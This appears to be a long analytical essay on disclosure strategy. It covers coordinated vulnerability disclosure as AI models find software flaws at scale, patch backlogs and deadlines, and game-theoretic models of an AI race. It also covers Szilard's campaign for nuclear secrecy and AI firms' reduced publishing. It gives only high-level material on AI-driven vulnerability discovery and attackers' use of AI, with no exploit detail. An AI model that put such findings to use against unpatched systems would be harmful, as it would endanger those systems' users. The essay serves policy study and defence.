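### When a state wants the flaw

Coordinated disclosure depends on the finder wanting the flaw fixed. An intelligence agency may not want this, because a flaw that lets it into a rival's computers becomes useless once the maker repairs it. The repair can't protect hospitals in the agency's own country without also protecting the rival's ministries.

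The United States has a process for deciding whether to keep a software flaw secret or report it. An agency that keeps a flaw secret risks others finding it or stealing it. Outsiders stole EternalBlue, an attack tool, from the National Security Agency, and others then reused it. An agency that estimates how likely its rivals are to discover a flaw independently should therefore also account for the chance that they steal it.

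Chinese regulations in force since September 2021 require makers to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a fix exists, and may not share them with any overseas organisation except the maker. The ministry therefore learns of many flaws before they are fixed, while foreign defenders can't get an early warning from Chinese researchers. The government could pass these flaws to its own hackers, though the regulations don't show whether it does.

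The available evidence on the rule's effects concerns publication. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* counted 2,099 flaws in Chinese firms' products published between October 2025 and September 2026. Of these, 94% had a CVE identifier and appeared in the US national database, and only 122 appeared in China's database alone. But Chinese firms disclose fewer flaws than American firms, and VulDB, an independent issuer, published 44% of the CVEs for Chinese firms' products on behalf of researchers. Information about these flaws still reaches other countries, in large part because people outside the firms report it. The data begin in 2024, well after the rule took effect, so they can't show how much Chinese firms would have published without it.

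Russia is further outside the shared system. It keeps its own national database, and only ten Russian makers had any CVEs between January 2024 and October 2026.

### How often a second party finds the same flaw

A 90-day wait is safe only if no attacker finds the flaw in those 90 days. In the stricter version of the earlier calculation, publishing an ordinary flaw became the better choice once there was more than about a one-in-three chance that attackers would have it anyway. A higher rate of rediscovery therefore weakens the case for waiting.

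Anthropic believes that AI is making vulnerability rediscovery more common. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports "a higher rate" as models improve, but gives no figure. Outside tests have had mixed results.

The security company Echo ran three models (Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese GLM-5.3) on the same three open-source projects. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the models found 121 distinct potential issues. Only one of these appeared in all three models' results, while 20 appeared in two and 100 in just one.

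Rediscovery was more common than the headline suggests. Counting each model's findings separately gives 100 + (20 × 2) + (1 × 3) = 143, and 43 of those were issues that at least one other model also found. So if one model found an issue, there was a 30% chance that at least one of the other two did as well. That is close to the one-third threshold, even with only two other models searching. The comparison is rough, because Echo's models were not attackers and some of the potential issues may be harmless.

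Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) found much more overlap in *HoF-Bench*. They gave ten cheap models the unrepaired code for 95 published flaws that AISLE, their company, had found with its AI system in eight open-source projects. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, found 62. However, the researchers told the models which files to examine, which removes a large part of the work, and AISLE sells the kind of tool they were testing.

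*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports a very different result from a smaller test that also pointed models at the right file. GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none.

Part of the explanation may be that some flaws are much easier for AI to find than others. In *HoF-Bench*, all ten models found the same 21 flaws, 18 of them in JavaScript or PHP, which many web applications use. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C, which programmers use for much basic infrastructure. Repeated attempts also helped. A single attempt found on average only 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four, and all the models' attempts together found 85 of the 95 flaws. A finder who considers only one attacker making one attempt will therefore underestimate the danger from many attackers who keep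 trying.

Low overlap would also have a drawback. If three strong models search the same code and find mostly different flaws, the code probably contains a great many. Each flaw is then more likely to stay secret, but fixing it protects users less because an attacker can use another.

Researchers were already worried in 2024 about what language models could do with software flaws. One group tested agents built on these models against published flaws and withheld its prompts, the instructions that made the agents work. This restraint was narrow because the flaws were already public. Simecek and colleagues had less reason for caution in 2026 and publicly released their dataset, along with a description of the simple scanner they used.

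### More reports than repairs

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in one monthly release in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise in disclosures.

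Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
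| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this situation as a queue. Finding more flaws normally improves security because defenders can fix them before an attack, but not when flaws arrive faster than an organisation can check them and deploy fixes. Overload also makes the organisation worse at sorting urgent reports from the rest.

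Findings also wait before they are reported to maintainers. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November. External security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without external review and warns that these may include false positives. Some reports in the apparent backlog may therefore need no patch.

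For maintainers, checking a report is the hard part. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the project first received polished reports of flaws that didn't exist, with invented functions and crashes, and Stenberg ended its bug bounty in February 2026. The reports then improved and kept coming. They are now mostly accurate about the code but often wrong about whether a bug endangers security, and many are duplicates because people run the same tools. Each one takes hours or days to assess, but once Stenberg has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick.

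Valsorda concludes that maintainers no longer owe anything special to people who report flaws confidentially. If maintainers and attackers can both run a good model, a confidential report offers neither rare insight nor much secrecy. This probably goes too far, because Echo's results suggest that a second model often finds different flaws, so a stranger's report can still contain something new. But Valsorda is right that attackers, like maintainers, are slowed down by having to sort real flaws from false ones.

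The volume of reports also makes it hard for outsiders to check a laboratory's claims. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic's dashboard partly addresses this with a ledger of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text that doesn't reveal the text but would change if the text did. Anthropic publishes the hash of each finding now and the details later, so anyone can check that the two match. A match shows that Anthropic had written the finding down by the time the hash appeared, but not that the flaw is real. VulnCheck also found that the numbers didn't match in an earlier version of the dashboard, which listed 421 patched findings while its ledger showed only 202 as fixed.

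So far, attackers seem to have gained little from this disclosure. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* finds that the share of the Glasswing firms' published flaws that attackers used within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4%. Most of the drop came from flaws that attackers were already using at the time of publication. The number of attacked flaws did not change, so the share fell largely because the firms published many more flaws that nobody attacked. This is better evidence that the extra disclosures did little harm than that attacks became rarer.

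Attackers have also begun to use AI to find flaws. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day attack that the company believes criminals or spies developed with AI. The attackers had planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the flaw first.

### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Its new policy and Anthropic's both shorten the wait before publication but differ in other ways.

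| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Old deadline | 90 days | 90 days |
| New deadline | 90 days for now, 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | From January 2027, 30 days for severe flaws and 45 for others |
| Old wait after a fix | Up to 30 days | 45 days |
| New wait after a fix | None; details come out on the deadline | 30 days |

Silvanovich argues that a separate delay between releasing a fix and publishing the flaw's details has become pointless, because attackers can use a language model to work out the flaw from the fix almost immediately. The delay then gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic keeps a delay so that users can install the fix before the full details appear. This delay may still hold off attackers who lack the skill or patience to study fixes, but Project Zero is more worried about other attackers.

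They also disagree about severity. Silvanovich would give all flaws the same deadline, since a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. This seems right for deciding how long to keep a flaw secret. A severe flaw does more damage if attackers find it during the wait, but also if the finder publishes before a fix, so severity doesn't favour a longer or shorter deadline. Anthropic's split makes more sense as a way to tell overworked maintainers what to fix first.

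Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* leaves more room for negotiation. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 extra days, and the company tries to agree on a pace before it sends many reports to one project. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Anthropic also negotiates longer timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws in technical standards, where many makers must change their products together. Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption are an extreme case. Project Zero has dropped most of its special cases, partly because there are now too many flaws to negotiate over, but it may still make rare exceptions for hardware.

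Neither is certain to stick to its timetable. Anthropic admits that it has not published some severe flaws it reported, even though their 90-day deadline has passed, and it is giving the maintainers another 30 days. Its hesitation to expose users is understandable, but a finder that threatens to publish and then doesn't will have trouble getting the next maintainer to hurry.

A shorter deadline puts pressure on makers but doesn't directly help the users who take three months to install a fix. If they don't install fixes sooner, publication will come earlier in the period when most of them are exposed. The new policies are therefore a bet that attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Project Zero is making the change gradually because it still sees short-term benefits in delay, and because makers had warned that an abrupt change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers.

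### Repairs made in a hurry

Faster patching can cause new failures. In November 2026, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had outages within about a week, and Hendrix and Faler cited reports that the rush to patch had caused them. The timing alone can't establish that, since large organisations also have outages for other reasons, and several may happen in the same week by chance.

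Software makers are releasing updates faster regardless. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, has moved to a two-week cycle for stable updates because AI finds so many bugs in Linux, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). More frequent updates leave less time to test each one and create more chances to release a bad one.

AI could also write the fixes, but it is not yet reliable at this. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered. Few patches succeeded. Many blocked some exploits but not others, or passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. The researchers chose hard cases,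 so the models may do better on ordinary ones.

Anthropic attaches a suggested patch to its reports where it can, which saves maintainers some work. But an incomplete patch can be worse than a late one. If the maintainers announce that the flaw is fixed and the finder publishes the details on schedule, attackers learn where to look for a way to exploit what the patch missed.

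## How rivalry between states changes what it pays to reveal

When researchers report a software flaw, their main worry is who will exploit it before users install the fix. When states compete to build a new technology, disclosure also affects how they behave, because each government decides how fast to go and how many safety checks to skip partly by watching its rival. A disclosure can therefore make an accident more or less likely even if it gives the rival no technical help. Game theorists have modeled such races to work out whether disclosure raises or lowers the risk.

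### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams, which could be companies or countries, to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner turns on its AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

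A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing. The laggard can overtake by being more reckless, so it compares two payoffs:

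- If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s, where s is the leader's safety level.
- If it overtakes, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so it expects slightly less than s − Δ.

The laggard stays behind as long as (1 − e) × s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore set safety as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

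With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.5. It would do so because winning would be worth almost 0.5 to it, and losing only 0.4. If enmity is 1, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 70%. If the two are tied, neither takes any precautions.

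The laggard never actually wins in this solution. The leader takes risks only because the laggard is close enough to threaten it.

### Knowing less can be safer

Armstrong and colleagues then compared races in which the teams know different amounts about capabilities. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race and recklessness gains a team little. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

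| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams don't even know their own strength, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has no reason to take extra risks. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this situation, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That description fits poorly now that developers routinely publish test scores for new models.

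More knowledge about capabilities does not always mean more danger, although the paper's abstract states this as a general rule. In the table, with enmity of 0.5 and μ of 1, telling everyone about both teams' capabilities cuts the risk from 56% to 42%. A team that knows only that it is weak will take chances in the hope that its rival is weak too, but it gives up if it can see that it is hopelessly behind.

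When μ is high, publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous instead of safer. If everyone knows both capabilities, the danger comes from races in which the two teams are close, whereas if each team knows only its own, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which can happen only when both are weak. Doubling μ roughly halves the chance that the teams are close, but it cuts the chance that both are weak to a quarter. At an enmity of 0.5, keeping capabilities secret becomes safer once μ passes about 1.67.

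The number of teams also affects the risk. With enmity and μ both at 1 and all capabilities public, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%. This matters for disclosure because publishing a method can bring in competitors that could not otherwise have entered the race.

### When luck helps decide the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a chance of winning that grows with the lead. If a state's score is ahead by d, its chance is

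1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where nobody knows which ideas will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to work. Decisiveness also determines whether it is better for states to know each other's capabilities. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and more dangerous just above that.

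Rivals who can see that they are evenly matched respond strongly to a change in the odds. If a small sacrifice of safety would decide the race, both make it. As luck becomes more important, the sacrifice gains them less and both quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, much of the risk comes from states that know they are weak and assume they are behind, and these states change their behaviour more slowly.

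Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is better early on and secrecy near the end. This is hard to apply because nobody can measure m, and governments act on what they believe it to be. The model also takes the state of knowledge as given. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that governments in it can't bluff, spy or choose what to reveal.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser also tests or deploys its technology, each state's precautions protect it from only part of the danger, so both take fewer precautions and the risk rises. This case is closer to AI, where developers in second and third place also release their models.

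To illustrate the model, they compare four cases from history:

- In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.
- In October 1957 the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States, which was close behind, sped up and launched its own within four months.
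- South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race.
- Most states without nuclear weapons accept a treaty under which they stay out of the race and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. They can all see how far behind they are.

The cases fit the model, but there is only one for each combination of gap size (small or large) and knowledge (public or private). The classification is also debatable. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the Soviet intercontinental missile, so the same demonstration gave information about both the space race, classed as public, and the missile race, classed as private. The missile case still shows that boasts can backfire. Khrushchev wanted the Americans to feel too far behind to compete, but they responded to his unverified claim by building more missiles.

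### Revealing strength and revealing methods

Both models cover what states know about each other's strength, but not what happens when a state publishes how it gained that strength. In the invented example of the AI model that breaks into mail servers, publishing the score of 41 out of 50 would change a rival's estimate of the lead, but publishing the training method would help the rival catch up.

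Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, enmity is 0.5, and publishing the method halves the lead. Under the formula for the leader's safety, publishing lowers safety from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 70%.

Bostrom makes the same argument without the algebra in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If everyone has the same algorithms and source code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are close to the leader. The leader then can't pause to make its system controllable, because if that takes six months of extra work, a competitor less than six months behind will overtake it. It also can't accept a handicap, such as a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

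Bostrom thinks this matters most in the last stages before very advanced AI. A method published many years earlier would have spread anyway by then, so a developer could publish early and stop later. But a developer that is free to stop can't credibly promise to share the eventual benefits, and that promise is one of the main attractions of openness. Rivals who expect a share have less reason to fear losing. In the formula, halving enmity cancels the effect of halving the lead. A leader that halved its lead by publishing could therefore be as careful as before if it also halved enmity by convincing its rivals that they would benefit, though that would be difficult.

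A large lead isn't always safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) analyse when states deploy a technology before they have learned to limit its risks. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, so giving it the method creates the danger. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Stafford and others, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. Bostrom's argument for protecting the leader's margin is therefore more convincing when competitors are wary than when they are bitter enemies.

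Bostrom is less sure about openness on capabilities. It helps governments and the public prepare and makes it easier for a government to see when to take over a leading project, but it may also intensify the race. He is more favourable to openness about goals and plans, which may build trust without giving away technical details.

News that something is possible is harder to classify, because it reveals some strength but also saves a rival from spending years on a dead end. In both models every state already knows that the technology can be built, so they are little help in understanding this kind of disclosure, and the history of nuclear physics is a better guide.

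### Szilard's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reports that leading British physicists thought the reaction would not work and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

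In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms can split. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons might split further atoms, and a bomb might be possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep such work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for it.

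On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, and warned of bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". He made no definite request but said that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own uranium experiments but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

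The Columbia group had found the same thing. German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on March 15, and the group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay printing them. When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons per split was still unpublished. He also thought that if the Americans withheld their results, the French would have to agree to secrecy, since they would be sharing their own results without seeing any American ones.

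At the end of March, Szilard's allies cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its work, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

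Joliot refused the proposal. He first cabled that it was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported on the Washington group's neutrons. Szilard explained that those were of a harmless kind, but Joliot cabled back that he wanted to publish. Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes the refusal to a single American letter that had reached print, but the French had several other reasons. They believed in open science, needed to be first to get money for nuclear power, and doubted that everybody would keep to a pact promoted by two refugees. They also thought that copies would reach Germany anyway. Later in April, Joliot wrote to Szilard that he agreed with a pact in principle, but that it would have to include every laboratory able to work on the question.

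This is the problem described earlier, in which each laboratory publishes because it expects another to. Szilard's plan dealt with part of it by protecting credit, but did less to build trust. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

The French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per split on April 22 (the true figure is about 2.5). In Germany, one physicist then wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. Weart concludes that the publication set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. These physicists approached their governments because the paper showed them that a chain reaction was a real possibility, even though it gave them no design for a bomb.

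It is unclear how much time silence would have gained. French and American groups had independently found the neutrons within weeks of each other, so German physicists might soon have done the same. But Weart knows of only two groups anywhere that were doing this difficult experiment. The paper also alerted Germany's enemies, so a successful pact might have delayed the British programme too.

### How the silence finally took hold

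Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but American physicists mostly continued. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor in February 1940 and suggested paying young physicists who withheld papers. The government committee on uranium took no action, and at a meeting in April an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

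In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium, an element suitable for bombs. They hadn't seen the connection with fission. Weeks earlier, Louis Turner of Princeton had written a paper predicting the whole route, and Szilard had persuaded him to delay it. The Berkeley article drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. The committee approved harmless papers for publication and showed sensitive ones only to selected researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates. Within a few weeks he controlled all American publication on fission, although he had no legal authority to do so.

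Emery-Xu and colleagues use this history to support their claim about decisiveness, arguing that scientists published freely while success was uncertain and began to conceal results as a bomb looked more achievable. The dates in Weart's account fit an explanation based on enmity at least as well. Szilard won Fermi over days after the occupation of Czechoslovakia, European physicists went quiet when the war began, and American editors agreed to censorship as France fell. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

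### Did withholding the graphite result matter?

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was low enough for graphite, a cheap form of carbon, to work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to keep it secret.

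Weart writes that publication might have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and the German programme turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. The silence also affected allied scientists. The French team escaped to England already committed to heavy water, and the British followed its lead.

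Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the German half of this story. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data, because both Fermi and Bothe had used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. The figures are in millibarns, a measure of how readily a material absorbs neutrons:

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
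|---|---|---|
| Bothe's German graphite | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Best American graphite | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | Bothe 7.5, Americans 4.9 | 3.2 |

The German graphite really was worse. It contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber, than any graphite Fermi's team considered. American manufacturers had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. The German manufacturer had used imported American coke until January 1940, then had to use poorer materials. Park and colleagues therefore call the German decision rational.

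Bothe was still wrong about why his graphite failed. He had reason to think it contained no boron, so he blamed the carbon itself and put its absorption at more than twice the true value. The American figure would have shown him that the problem was impurity. But Wilhelm Hanle, another physicist in the German programme, found the boron a few months later without American help, and the army still abandoned graphite in February 1942. Knowing the cause would not have given Germany purer coke. After the war, a manager at the German manufacturer claimed that it could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Publication might therefore have made some difference, though probably much less than Weart suggests.

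Withholding a method delays a rival only if the method is what the rival lacks. An estimate of what a state would gain from a paper should therefore take into account the state's materials, equipment and staff as well as its scientists' knowledge.

### What the missing papers gave away

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Early in the war he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. According to a second-hand Soviet account quoted by the science bookseller Ptak, the lack of any American response to Flerov's discovery also helped convince the Soviets.

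Flerov was right, but a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books says it isn't clear that his letter would have made a difference by itself. Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British government report that an atomic bomb was feasible, as well as information about a German project. Stalin restarted nuclear research in 1942, but progress was slow. He ordered a crash programme only in August 1945, after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and showed everyone that the bomb worked.

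A reader can learn from silence only by knowing what would normally be published. Suppose a Soviet physicist starts with a 20% suspicion that a secret project exists. If it does, there is a 90% chance that a year will pass without papers. If it doesn't, the chance is 5%. After a year without papers, the physicist should be 82% sure that the project exists. But if the field often goes quiet for ordinary reasons, so that a year without papers has a 60% chance even if there is no project, the same silence raises the suspicion only to 27%.

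Secrecy is therefore easiest to notice when it begins suddenly in a busy, open field. AI companies now withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons, so any single omission is less revealing. A government ban on publishing about a whole topic would be more conspicuous. Breit let harmless papers through, which may have made the secrecy less obvious, but Flerov still noticed it.

Flerov inferred from the gap in the journals that the Americans were taking the bomb seriously, but he could not learn from it how to purify graphite or make plutonium. Soviet spies supplied much of that, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. According to the review, Soviet scientists also benefited from public information such as Smyth's history, which the American government released after the war.

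### Talk of a race

Secrecy on both sides also hid the weakness of the German programme. American scientists pressed on partly because they feared Germany was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. But better information might not have stopped the project. They also cite the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

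Fears like these are one reason to be careful about describing AI development as a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper on an AI race for strategic advantage discusses the rhetoric of such a race as well as its risks. In 2017, for example, Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". If governments believe this, they will see losing as much worse. In the two-team model, when the lead is 0.3, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from 40% to 70%, even though neither team's technology has changed.

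Talk of a race can also make a contest seem more decisive than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may lead states to give up safety for an advantage that doesn't exist. Their example was excitement about language models at a time when experts thought human-level AI was decades away, but it has held up poorly because progress has since been much faster than those experts expected. States can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a real advance as hype, which may leave them less time to prepare.

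A race may exist even when there is a risk of inflaming it. Because of that risk, people who argue for secrecy by pointing to a rival, as some did with China in the 2026 dispute over code-breaking results, should say what they know about that rival's abilities. The American missile build-up was an expensive result of guessing at a rival's abilities.

### What rivals could share

If publishing methods reduces the leader's lead, rivals could look for research that makes caution easier. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also suspects that outsiders are especially useful in safety work, because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance.

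Armstrong and colleagues don't include such a technique in their two-team model, but a small extension shows how much it would help the leader. Suppose the technique reduces how much safety lowers a team's score, so that the score is c − k × s, with k below 1. If both teams have it, the leader can maintain safety of Δ/(k × e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, halving the penalty for safety (k = 0.5) raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6.

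The leader would do at least as well by keeping the technique to itself. The laggard would then have to give up more safety to overtake, so the leader could maintain a safety level of Δ/(k + e − 1), or full safety if k + e is 1 or less. This level is also 0.6 in the example, and it is never lower than the level with sharing. The reasons to share come from two possibilities this version leaves out. A laggard may win by luck, or deploy its own system after losing, and in both cases its precautions protect the leader too.

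Sharing hurts the leader more if the technique also improves the laggard's system. If it closes a third of the gap, the lead falls to 0.2 and the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.4, which is still above the 0.3 it could manage before the technique existed. If it closes half, the leader's safety is back at 0.3, and if it closes more than half, the leader has to be less careful than it was without the technique. Whether to share a piece of research therefore depends on how much safer it would make the laggard compared with how much of the lead it would give away. A method for keeping an AI model inside its test environment might be worth sharing, but a method for making the model follow complicated instructions reliably might not be, because it would also make the model more useful for attacks.

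Leaders could also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without an outside enforcer if both sides gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is moderate. A likely reason is that a laggard just behind the leader would rather try to win, while a leader far in front has little reason to share its discoveries.

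Such a deal also requires the leader to be able to detect cheating by the laggard. Nuclear inspectors can visit reactors and account for uranium, but a research team can work on a forbidden training method in an ordinary office. A similar agreement on AI would therefore probably have to limit things that inspectors can count, such as chips and data centres.

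## Why AI companies publish less about their methods

Private companies hold most AI methods, and they compete with firms in their own country as well as with foreign ones. Game theorists' models of a race leave out this domestic competition because they treat each state as a single competitor with a lead to protect. The leading American developers now reveal much less about how they build their models than they did a few years ago. They often cite safety, but a company that only wanted to stay ahead of its competitors would disclose about as little.

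### What companies stopped publishing

According to Semafor, large technology companies spent about a decade recruiting academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing their breakthroughs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) marked the end of that period. It disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that OpenAI had trained it on public and licensed data, then adjusted it using human feedback. An informed reader could have guessed most of this. The report gave no further details of the model's design, including its size, or of the hardware, computing power, make-up of the data or training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as the reasons.

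Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company kept quiet about GPT-4's methods mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, in *Fortune*). OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to copy the model quickly. Sutskever expected safety to become an important reason later, once models had more harmful abilities.

OpenAI published GPT-4's test scores and a system card and sold access to the model, but did not disclose how it was built. Semafor reported that by early 2024, the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

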